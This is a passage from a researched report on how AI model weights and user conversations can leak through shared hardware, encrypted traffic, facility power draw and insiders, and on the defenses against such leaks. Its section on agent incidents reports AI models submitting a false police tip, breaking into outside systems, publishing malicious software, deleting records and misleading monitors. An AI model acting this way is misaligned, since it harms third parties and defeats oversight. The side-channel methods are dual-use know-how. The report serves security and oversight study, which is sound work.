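Giving up the noise from other customers' programs is a good trade only if hostile programs are also removed. Hertogh and colleagues ran their attacks on servers reserved for a single customer to avoid endangering anyone else. Amazon and Google confirmed to them that these servers have the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in whose virtual machines may run there. If an intruder takes over one job on a reserved server, the barriers between that job and the others are no stronger than in a shared cloud, and there may be less noise to interfere with an attack.

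An AI company can also let strangers' code onto its own machines. In CyberScoop's account of the attack, the researchers describe cloud providers' business as "to provide remote code execution as a service". AI companies do something similar when they let customers run programs alongside a model, or when they run agents that write and execute code. Even a company that owns every machine in the cluster may not know what an agent's next program will do. Cloudflare was in this position as the sole operator of a service that ran other people's code.

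Customers who only send requests are less dangerous because they can't time the hardware from inside, but they can still time the replies. Song and colleagues describe an earlier attack called SpliceLeak, in which an ordinary user of a service recovered another user's private prompt from how quickly the service began to answer. A dedicated cluster doesn't prevent this if all the customers use the same model servers. Their overlapping requests still create noise, which may hide some of what each customer is doing.

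An operator can keep outsiders' and agents' code off the servers in its cluster that hold the weights. It can also separate programs within one server. When Song and colleagues had the spy and the victim share a memory controller, which manages access to main memory, the victim's activity delayed the spy's reads by 336 billionths of a second. With separate controllers the delay was 0.3 billionths, too small for the spy to use. Separate controllers close only the leak through main memory, and the virtual machines that Zhang and colleagues tested leaked through the links between their GPUs.

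## What outsiders can read from a facility's traffic and power draw

An observer who can't run code in a data center can still record the traffic and electricity that cross its boundary. Replies to users travel over public networks, and a utility monitors the incoming power lines. Both connections carry many activities at once, which often hides individual activities in the power draw, because the draw of every machine adds up to one total. Mixing hides less in the traffic, because each packet carries its destination address unencrypted, so an observer can usually sort the packets into separate conversations.

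### The shape of an encrypted reply

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the user can start reading. The service encrypts each piece with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides the words, but each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a small, constant amount. Anyone on the network path can see how long each piece is and when it passes.

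In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timings reveal what a conversation is about. Their observer only records traffic and could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and asked 28 commercially available models 100 versions of that question, repeating each version 100 times. For contrast, they asked each model 11,716 unrelated Quora questions once. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded traffic, leaving out a fifth of the money-laundering questions so that the classifiers had to recognize the topic in new wording.

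The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models, where guessing would score about 50%. The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags.

In that test, however, nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network, that base rate would be far lower. McDonald and Bar Or therefore used their results to calculate what the precision would be if ordinary conversations outnumbered sensitive ones by 10,000 to one. The table shows the results for six of the 28 models.

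| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, from Microsoft | 1.0 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-plus, from Alibaba | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic | 6.0 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, from Google | 55.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
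| Nova Pro, from Amazon | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. An observer would miss four in five sensitive conversations, but every conversation they flagged would be sensitive. For eight models, the projected precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

The 100% precision figure is less certain than it looks, because it probably means only that there were no false alarms among about 2,340 ordinary test conversations. Several models have a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm in a test of that size would produce, and 2,340 is also a fifth of the Quora questions. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 5,000 would most likely raise no false alarms in such a test. Yet if ordinary conversations outnumbered sensitive ones 10,000 to one, that classifier would raise ten false alarms for each sensitive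 conversation it found at 20% recall. McDonald and Bar Or themselves call for a conservative reading, since they extrapolated from a limited test.

Even so, the other conversations protected the sensitive one only by outnumbering it. The classifier examined each conversation's packets separately, so the others did not obscure its traffic pattern the way neighbors' programs obscure the delays on a shared server. A larger service with more users would make the search longer without making any one reply harder to classify. Other traffic would hide a conversation better if many conversations shared one encrypted tunnel, as they may on a company's private network, because the observer could no longer sort them by address.

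### Old attempts to recognize websites

Researchers tried much the same thing with websites for years before chatbots existed. In website fingerprinting, an observer guesses which site someone is visiting from the sizes, timing and direction of encrypted packets. Researchers reported very high accuracy in laboratory tests. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, tested the method on genuine traffic from Tor, a network that relays web traffic to hide who is visiting which site. They found that accuracy fell as the number of sites to recognize grew.

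Whisper Leak has not had a comparable test on real users. McDonald and Bar Or generated all the conversations themselves, each with a single question, and expect that the variety of real traffic could reduce accuracy. They also say accuracy could rise if the observer had longer conversations or several by the same person. A larger set of recordings also helps, since every classifier kept improving as it trained on more of the 121,111 conversations they collected with one model.

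Random variation in the model's wording gave no clear protection either. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, made a difference in accuracy too small to rule out luck.

### Padding and batching

After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each piece of a reply. Cloudflare had already done so in response to an earlier attack, in which researchers inferred the length of each token and used a language model to guess sentences that fit those lengths. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o-mini, this padding lowered the classifier's combined score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think that is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current methods, because an observer looking for rare conversations needs near-perfect scores. Sending fake packets had a similar effect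 on OpenAI's version of the model but required two to three times as much traffic.

Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were sending several tokens in each message before anyone asked for a defense. They probably did this to reduce the number of messages or screen updates, but it also hides the length of individual tokens. Traffic from Gemini 1.5 Flash, with about 55 tokens per message, was among the hardest to read, while Alibaba's 4.4 tokens per message gave little protection. An engineer who sent smaller batches to make replies appear more smoothly would weaken this defense without changing any security setting.

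Batching only partly explains why some services leak less than others. Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token at a time and still resisted the classifiers, and GPT-4o-mini leaked much less from Microsoft's servers than from OpenAI's. Something in how each company delivers replies seems to make the difference, but the tests do not isolate what.

All of these leaks concern what users discuss. The sizes and timings of replies give no direct information about the model's weights, and the observer in these experiments was not looking for the weights. Moving the model to a dedicated cluster would change these leaks little, because the cluster would still send each user's replies separately.

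### Why independent loads blur and synchronized ones add up

Electricity is different because the utility's line carries only the sum. Suppose a facility has 10,000 machines, and the power draw of each typically varies by 1 kilowatt around its average. If the machines work independently, some rise while others fall, and most of the variation cancels. The total varies by

√10,000 × 1 kW = 100 kW.

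If they all rise and fall in step, nothing cancels:

10,000 × 1 kW = 10,000 kW = 10 MW.

The same machines therefore produce a swing 100 times as large when one job synchronizes them. Between these extremes, the variation depends on the correlation ρ between any two machines, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move together. For N machines that each vary by σ, the total varies by

σ√(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

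A correlation of only 0.01 raises the total in this example from 100 kilowatts to about 1 megawatt, because even slight coordination makes the cancellation much weaker.

Power companies have depended on this cancellation for a century. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) calls it load diversity and gives the example of air conditioners. Millions of them run more in a heat wave, but they don't all switch on and off at the same second, so the total stays smooth. Utilities could manage the grid without knowing what any customer was doing, and they installed meters that record only coarse totals. Together, the smooth load and coarse metering reveal very little about any one appliance, though nobody planned them to protect customers' secrets.

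Training a large model removes that cover because tens of thousands of chips compute and pause nearly in lockstep, so the swings in their power draw add up behind a single substation. Bashir and colleagues point out that if the same chips were spread over hundreds of sites and ran separate workloads, as in an older cloud, the swings would partly cancel out.

A dedicated AI facility can run many jobs at once. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a changing population of jobs that occupy groups of machines for hours or days. If the 10,000 machines ran 25 independent jobs of equal size, each job's power draw would swing by 400 kilowatts and the total by about 2 megawatts, so each job would be fairly well hidden. But an observer may be able to separate jobs whose power draw varies at different frequencies, as with the fixed-frequency noise of power supplies.

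### What instruments have recorded

Many papers on these power swings rely on simulations, but Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured a large training job on racks of H100 chips. Their paper, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), reports that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while exchanging data. Most of the variation in the recording repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. The paper also states that a single data center's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts, but that figure comes from a supplier's case study.

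The clearest view from outside comes from Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility that uses synchrophasors, instruments that take precisely timed readings of voltage and current, here 30 times a second. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) applied a statistical method to such readings from a 100-megawatt AI training load. The method compares the strength of each frequency from one minute to the next and marks abrupt changes in the pattern. In three hours of data from July 2025, it marked the beginning and end of all five major bursts of faster activity and marked no changes during the quiet stretches.

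Over two months of the same record, some patterns lasted for days, disappeared and came back. On one day in July, components at 0.4 and 0.8 cycles per second vanished together. Mishra and colleagues link such changes to new job schedules and training configurations. But they had no data center log to check this against, and they judged the method's accuracy by comparing its results with a plot of the readings.

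A rhythm in a facility's power draw is also easier to detect than to explain. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents on how data centers behave on the grid, reports that a cycle of about 0.40 hertz in Dominion's year-long record was at first mistaken for a grid fault. It also notes that measurements taken outside a facility don't always show whether a customer has cut its workload or switched to backup power, because the two can look identical.

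Some large numbers are partly measured and partly simulated. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford derived the power draw of a 40-megawatt cluster from a real job on H100 chips. When the job hit a fault, the modeled draw fell at up to 193.7 megawatts per second. This figure is a good guide to how abrupt such changes could be, but weaker evidence of what a particular substation has experienced.

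Other studies simulate how the grid would respond to an assumed load pattern. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, simulated a load that alternates between 50% and 100% of its maximum once a second. They found that two data centers can amplify or partly cancel each other's effect on the grid, depending on location and timing. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that nearly all the simulation work on oscillations used synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from computer activity logs. Such studies can show which swings would be dangerous, but not how visible a real training run is.

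| Study | Evidence | Main result for an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | Readings from racks in a large training job | A rhythm mostly between 0.2 and 3 hertz |
| Mishra and colleagues | Utility's readings of a 100-megawatt load | A main rhythm below 1 hertz, bursts up to 7 hertz, changes every few days |
| Stanford group | 40-megawatt trace derived from a real job | Changes of up to 193.7 megawatts per second |
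| Krajacic and colleagues | Simulated load and simulated grid | Two sites can reinforce or partly cancel each other |

### What a rhythm gives away

A strong, regular swing in power draw suggests that a large training job is running. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that serving finished models to users doesn't create similar patterns. The time between swings could reveal roughly how long each training step takes, and longer dips could reveal when the job pauses to save its progress or recover from a fault. A competitor might learn how long a run lasted and how smoothly it went. An observer gets less detail than Gargiulo and Kulp did from a sensor on a single card's cable, but needs no access to the building.

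None of these power studies reports reading weights from a facility's electricity use, which is a poor way to obtain them. A chip can change its power draw within microseconds, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that its power supply smooths the current it takes from the grid, so changes at the facility level take about 50 milliseconds. Everything that happens to individual weights in that time, across all the chips, is blended into one value. Synchronization makes the chips' shared activity easier to see, but each chip's small differences are still lost in the total.

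Even if each of a synchrophasor's 30 readings per second somehow conveyed ten bits about the weights, copying the 70-billion-parameter model from MIRI's example would take about 59 years. The large swings in power draw also come from training, when the weights keep changing, whereas a finished model's draw is much smoother.

Utilities are moving away from the coarse meter at these sites, though. Mishra and colleagues report that utilities increasingly rely on synchrophasors because they lack adequate models of how AI loads behave. A synchrophasor's thirty readings a second may even be faster than what the operator collects from its own building. At a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, Meta's polling system reads critical electrical equipment every three seconds at best, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani,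 Piga and colleagues, 2026). Meta's sensors cover far more places than a utility's do, but the utility's could show a rhythm that repeats every 2.5 seconds more clearly.

### Smoothing that protects the grid

Utilities object to these swings because they can strain transformers and cause damaging vibrations in generators. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits the variation of a large customer's power at any one frequency to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. Facility operators have started to smooth their power draw, which also removes detail that an outsider could read.

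*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a power unit that sits between a rack and the rest of the building and smooths changes in the rack's draw. Capacitors and inductors absorb the fastest changes. A battery handles slower ones by charging when the draw falls and discharging when it rises, so that a drop of 80% within milliseconds reaches the grid as a gradual decline over 30 seconds or more. The prototype handled 10 kilowatts, a fraction of what a modern AI rack draws.

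The battery's control equation makes it possible to estimate how much detail this removes. If β is the maximum rate of change, as a fraction of full power per second, a swing that repeats f times a second reaches the grid at a fraction

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

of its original size. The Stanford group's 40-megawatt example has a limit of 2 megawatts per second, or β = 0.05.

| Time between repeats | Share of the swing that reaches the grid |
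|---|---|
| A third of a second | 0.3% |
| 2.5 seconds | 2% |
| 22 seconds | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 98% |

The battery would nearly erase the rhythm of individual training steps, which repeated every 2.5 seconds in Dominion's record. Jensen and colleagues tested their unit on a trace whose largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, and those would still be visible at a sixth of their size. The rise in power at the start of a job and the fall at the end would hardly change. An outsider could therefore still learn that a big run had begun, but much less about how it was going.

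The battery also adds no noise. It shrinks the racks' random variation and their common rhythm by the same proportion, so the rhythm becomes harder to see only against noise from other sources, such as cooling equipment, other customers on the grid or the measuring instrument. An observer can reduce that noise by averaging over many cycles of a rhythm that repeats thousands of times a day.

The other main method is software that fills the gaps with dummy calculations. Ardestani and colleagues used it on a Meta training cluster that spanned a region. The software can draw up to about 800 extra watts per chip, and it reduces that load when the real job needs the hardware. In their published measurements, the training pulses disappeared and the job lost less than 3% of its performance. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company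 has used on real training jobs.

A battery smooths the power draw that the utility measures but doesn't change the draw of the chips themselves, so sensors in the rack still record every pause. Dummy calculations do change the chips' draw. This would make it harder for an operator to detect unusual power use, such as that of an unauthorized job, unless its monitor can subtract the dummy work.

Smoothing a facility's power draw is a new unplanned defense that comes with scale, since a small cluster's swings wouldn't trouble a utility. How much it hides depends on what the grid needs. A facility could satisfy Southern Company while its power draw still swung regularly by just under 10 megawatts, which anyone with a good instrument on the line could easily see. Operators also have reasons to smooth no more than they must. When Choukse and colleagues simulated Nvidia's built-in smoothing on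 their recorded job, keeping the chips at or above 90% of maximum power, energy use rose by 10.5%.

The built-in version also wears out. Choukse and colleagues expected it to last a reasonable time compared with a chip's usual five years, but Oracle puts its life at one to two years, depending on use. Meta's software does not wear out, but the company's engineers turn it on with a single setting and could leave it off for a job too small to concern the utility.

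## Case reports of theft and late detection

In the experiments described so far, researchers attacked their own equipment or recorded traffic they had generated, so they always knew an attack was under way. The victim of a real theft has to discover it. Case reports can therefore show how long a theft went unnoticed and how it was discovered, but they are much less useful for explaining why detection took so long.

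None of the cases below is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and no AI company appears to have publicly confirmed one. Perhaps the nearest example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, when someone posted the weights online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Noise probably made no difference there, since many people could download the weights legitimately and the leaker posted them openly.

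### A year of copying at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centers. According to Information Age, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, about two weeks before he left. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that, while still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another.

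According to the indictment, soon after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads. By that account, Google discovered the copying about 19 months after it began, although its logs had recorded the activity.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of trade secret theft against Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of that crime and seven of economic espionage (The Hacker News, 2026). In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *Former Google engineer sentenced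 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the September sentence was one year in prison minus a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and its backers, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ordinary work traffic could easily have hidden Ding's copying. Spread over 11 months, 2,000 pages comes to about six pages a day. If the pages were mostly text, the collection might fill 10 megabytes, compared with 70,000 megabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example. At Ding's pace, copying that model would take more than 6,000 years. He also had a work-related reason to open documents about data centers, and the destination may not have looked strange because he sent them to a cloud service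 that Google runs.

But the same delay would have occurred if nobody was checking uploads of this kind, or if nobody followed up on a monitor's alarm, and in either case a quieter network would have made no difference. The uploads do not seem to have been too faint to detect, since Google's existing records were enough once the company had a reason to look at one employee. For 19 months it had no reason to pick that employee out of a very large workforce, which is closer to the base-rate problem than to a weak signal.

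### Five weeks at xAI

A second insider case moved much faster. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Li uploaded confidential data to personal storage on July 25, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology.

If those dates are right, xAI discovered the copying, confronted Li and went to court within 34 days. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's unproven claim that he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to hide it. xAI also sued OpenAI in a separate case, which a federal judge dismissed for the second time in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code,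 Ex-Staff* reports that the judge considered the conduct xAI complained of, such as asking about past projects, a "routine" part of hiring. The ruling concerned OpenAI's role, so it does not settle what Li did.

The cases differ in too many other ways to show that xAI, a younger and smaller company, had less background activity for a thief to hide in. Li allegedly copied the data days before resigning, whereas Ding had finished most of his copying months before he resigned. A resignation gives an employer an obvious reason to review someone's recent activity, particularly if the person is joining a competitor. An employee who copies a little at a time and stays in the job gives the employer no such reason, even on a quiet network.

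### Copying through the front door

Some copying requires no access to a company's internal systems. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

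| Laboratory | Exchanges | Anthropic's evidence for who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit the company's public product plans |

Here other people's activity plainly helped hide the distillation. The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic says one network, with more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. Across all three campaigns, the average was only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use. But usage varied widely, and Moonshot used hundreds of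 accounts, so each must have handled thousands of exchanges.

The requests stood out once Anthropic compared accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, much as chips in a training cluster synchronize their work. Monitoring each account separately would have missed most of these patterns.

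Anthropic gives no starting dates, so it is harder to say how long the cover lasted. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The campaign was by far the largest of the three, which may have made it easier to notice. MiniMax had still collected a great deal by the time Anthropic detected it.

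These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says it has high confidence in them, and that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it published its conclusions without the underlying records, in a post where it also argues for US export controls on advanced chips.

The US government has since made similar accusations. On September 8, 2026, three security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The dispute is largely over whether a company may distill a competitor's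 model without permission.

Distillation also takes a model's answers rather than its weights. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 tokens of about four characters, together they would fill 64 gigabytes, close to the 70 gigabytes of weights in MIRI's example model. A thief with the weights could run the model immediately on suitable hardware, while a competitor with the answers would still need a model of its own and the chips and skill to train it on them. The resulting model may imitate the original well on the tasks those answers cover and poorly on others.

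Stealing a model's weights and copying the model through its answers call for different defenses. An operator can keep weights from leaving, but a service has to send answers to its customers. Moving Claude to a dedicated cluster would not reduce the number of customers, since they would all move with it.

### A false tip in the logs

AI agents can act as insiders too, and some of their unwanted actions have taken months to come to light. In the best-known example from 2026, which involved neither theft nor model weights, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic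 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept a false lead from detectives but also removed the best chance of an early complaint. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

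The dates alone don't show why the tip went unnoticed. The monitor may have been overloaded by a huge number of harmless test actions, since one more completed form looks much like success in a test that consists of doing things on web pages. It is also possible that nobody had examined the logs, or that the monitor was checking for other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic described the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other incidents such as models getting around restrictions on data, and judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

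Four more serious incidents give better evidence about volume. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The download was exfiltration by an AI agent, though from an outside company's system rather than from Anthropic's.

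On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic partly blames the number of transcripts for the delay. It had so many, and wanted to disclose the incidents so quickly, that it relied on an AI agent to search them, and the search missed a whole set.

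It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, or one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed.

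The volume of transcripts delayed the discovery because searching them all would have taken a lot of work, so the first search left some out. This differs from the theory of hidden messages, in which noise blurs the signal. The transcripts here were long and explicit, and Anthropic reports that the models never tried to conceal what they had done. The fourth incident was plain once someone included its transcript in the search.

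Some monitors would have missed incidents even if they had checked everything. When Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the incident with the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Reducing background activity would not fix that mistake, because the misleading statements were in the transcript being reviewed.

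### Thefts that never reach the record

Someone eventually noticed every theft described here. Published cases leave out the thefts that noise hid completely, which would show its effect most clearly. This omission can even make busy facilities look safer than they are. Suppose that thieves copy data from 20 busy facilities and 20 quiet ones, and that the owners notice one theft in ten at the busy sites and one in two at the quiet ones. The public record would contain two thefts from busy facilities and ten from quiet ones. A reader who took those counts at face value would conclude that busy facilities are five times safer, even though both groups had the same number of thefts and the busy ones only detected fewer of them.

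Detection times have a similar bias. Google's 19 months and Anthropic's 72 days are on record because someone eventually noticed. A copy made in 2022 that nobody has noticed yet would raise the average, but it cannot be counted. The true delays are therefore probably longer than the known cases suggest, and more case reports of the same kind would not show how much longer.

Victims also decide much of what the public learns. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. xAI described its loss in a legal complaint, so it had a strong incentive to make the loss sound serious. A company that found a theft and feared for its reputation might say nothing unless a law or a prosecution forced it to. A criminal trial tests the evidence more strictly, as Ding's partial acquittal illustrates, but it decides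 whether a person committed a crime and seldom needs to establish why monitoring failed to detect the theft.

Cases in which noise prevented a theft are even harder to find. If an eavesdropper once parked outside a data center and recorded only noise, the operator has no incident to report and the eavesdropper has no reason to publish the failure. Zhao and colleagues could say how often noise defeated the older methods on Google's servers because they made the attempts themselves and counted them. The noise would have worked just as well against a real spy making the same attempts, but Google would probably have had no record of them.

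## What standards and expert assessments rely on instead of chance noise

Security standards have to use measures that an inspector can check, so noise that protects a building without leaving a record is a poor candidate. Governments faced this problem with radio emissions decades before there were model weights to protect, and they chose walls, filters and distances. Recent proposals for AI data centers borrow those measures and add a limit on how fast data can leave.

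### From teleprinters to TEMPEST

A declassified 1972 internal history by the US National Security Agency (NSA) traces the problem to the Second World War. An engineer at Bell Labs noticed that a machine for encrypting teleprinter messages caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and found that the spikes revealed the original text. The Army was skeptical, so the company's engineers set up their equipment in Manhattan, about 80 feet from a working Army code room across the street. From an hour of recordings, they recovered about three-quarters of the text, despite whatever electrical noise the city made.

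Bell Labs proposed shielding the machine, filtering the lines connected to it, and masking its signals with others. The Army found the modified machine too awkward to use and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet wide around their communications centers.

The NSA gave this field the code name TEMPEST. The public learned of the danger in 1985 from the researcher Wim van Eck. As MIRI recounts, he showed that someone parked outside a building could pick up stray radio waves from a computer monitor and rebuild the picture on a television.

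The main protections have changed little since. Signals weaken with distance, and in open space doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. Metal shielding blocks radio waves, while filters let electricity into a room but stop higher-frequency signals from leaving on the same wires. Engineers also keep equipment that handles secrets apart from ordinary equipment and cables, so that a secret signal cannot leak onto a telephone line, for example, and leave the building. Fiber-optic links make this separation easier because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), they neither produce nor pick up electromagnetic emanations.

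### Testing a wall and testing clutter

Attenuation is the loss of a signal's power as it passes through a barrier. Engineers measure it in decibels, and every 10 decibels divides the power by 10. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures designed to an NSA specification attenuated signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels, so only about one ten-billionth of the power got through. An inspector can measure the attenuation with a transmitter inside and a receiver outside, and can repeat the test after someone cuts a new hole for a cable.

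A shield can protect far more than neighboring machines do. By the earlier rough estimate, 1,000 unrelated cards multiply the number of traces an eavesdropper needs by about 1,000 at most. A 100-decibel shield could multiply it by up to 10 billion. The Kraken researchers expected metal shielding to solve the problem. They used 2 million traces to learn a little about three weights. At BarraCUDA's recording rate of about 2 million traces a day, getting the same result through such a shield could take up to about 27 million years.

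A real enclosure for AI racks would do worse, because it needs openings for air, power and optical fiber. The calculation also assumes that the listener's receiver is the main source of noise. A shield around a whole hall weakens the target's signal and the neighbors' clutter equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. The shield works by reducing both to far below the receiver's noise, where the clutter adds almost no protection.

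An inspector could measure the ambient noise, but the result would hold only for the hour and mix of jobs measured. Since an eavesdropper can wait for the quietest hour, a standard would have to guarantee a minimum noise level, and the operator might have to run machines that would otherwise sit idle to meet it. The measurement also wouldn't show how much of the noise an eavesdropper could filter out.

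Better attack methods can make the same noise less protective, as happened on Google's Cloud Run. They would also help against a shield, but a builder can compensate by specifying another 20 decibels of attenuation. A defender can't raise ambient noise the same way, because it depends on how busy other tenants are.

### RAND's five security levels

The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and listed example measures for each level.

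| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against emissions | Limits on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | None | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | None | One option caps what researchers can extract, for example at 1% of the weights' size per year |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks | A hardware cap on all connections combined, for example 5% per year |
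| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Injected noise, time delays and other tools | A completely isolated network, with strict limits on any outside connection |

These measures use noise only at SL5, where an operator injects it on purpose. None of them relies on clutter or traffic that happens to be there, and one removes some of it. From SL3 upward, a machine that stores weights may not run less secure programs or serve other organizations, "as is common in cloud providers". A developer that follows this rule loses the noise those programs and organizations would have added, and RAND does not treat that as a loss.

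RAND's measures against insiders at SL3 also depend little on spotting suspicious traffic. Most staff who work with the weights can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests that at most 20 people be able to make full copies, and that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. It also relies on colleagues to notice worrying behavior. It cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed such behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out.

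RAND offers the levels as a rough tool for comparing a company's measures with the security it wants, not as a standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### A draft standard for SL5

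The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a company could build to. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that runs the project, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without extra effort, AI will probably automate much of AI research before then.

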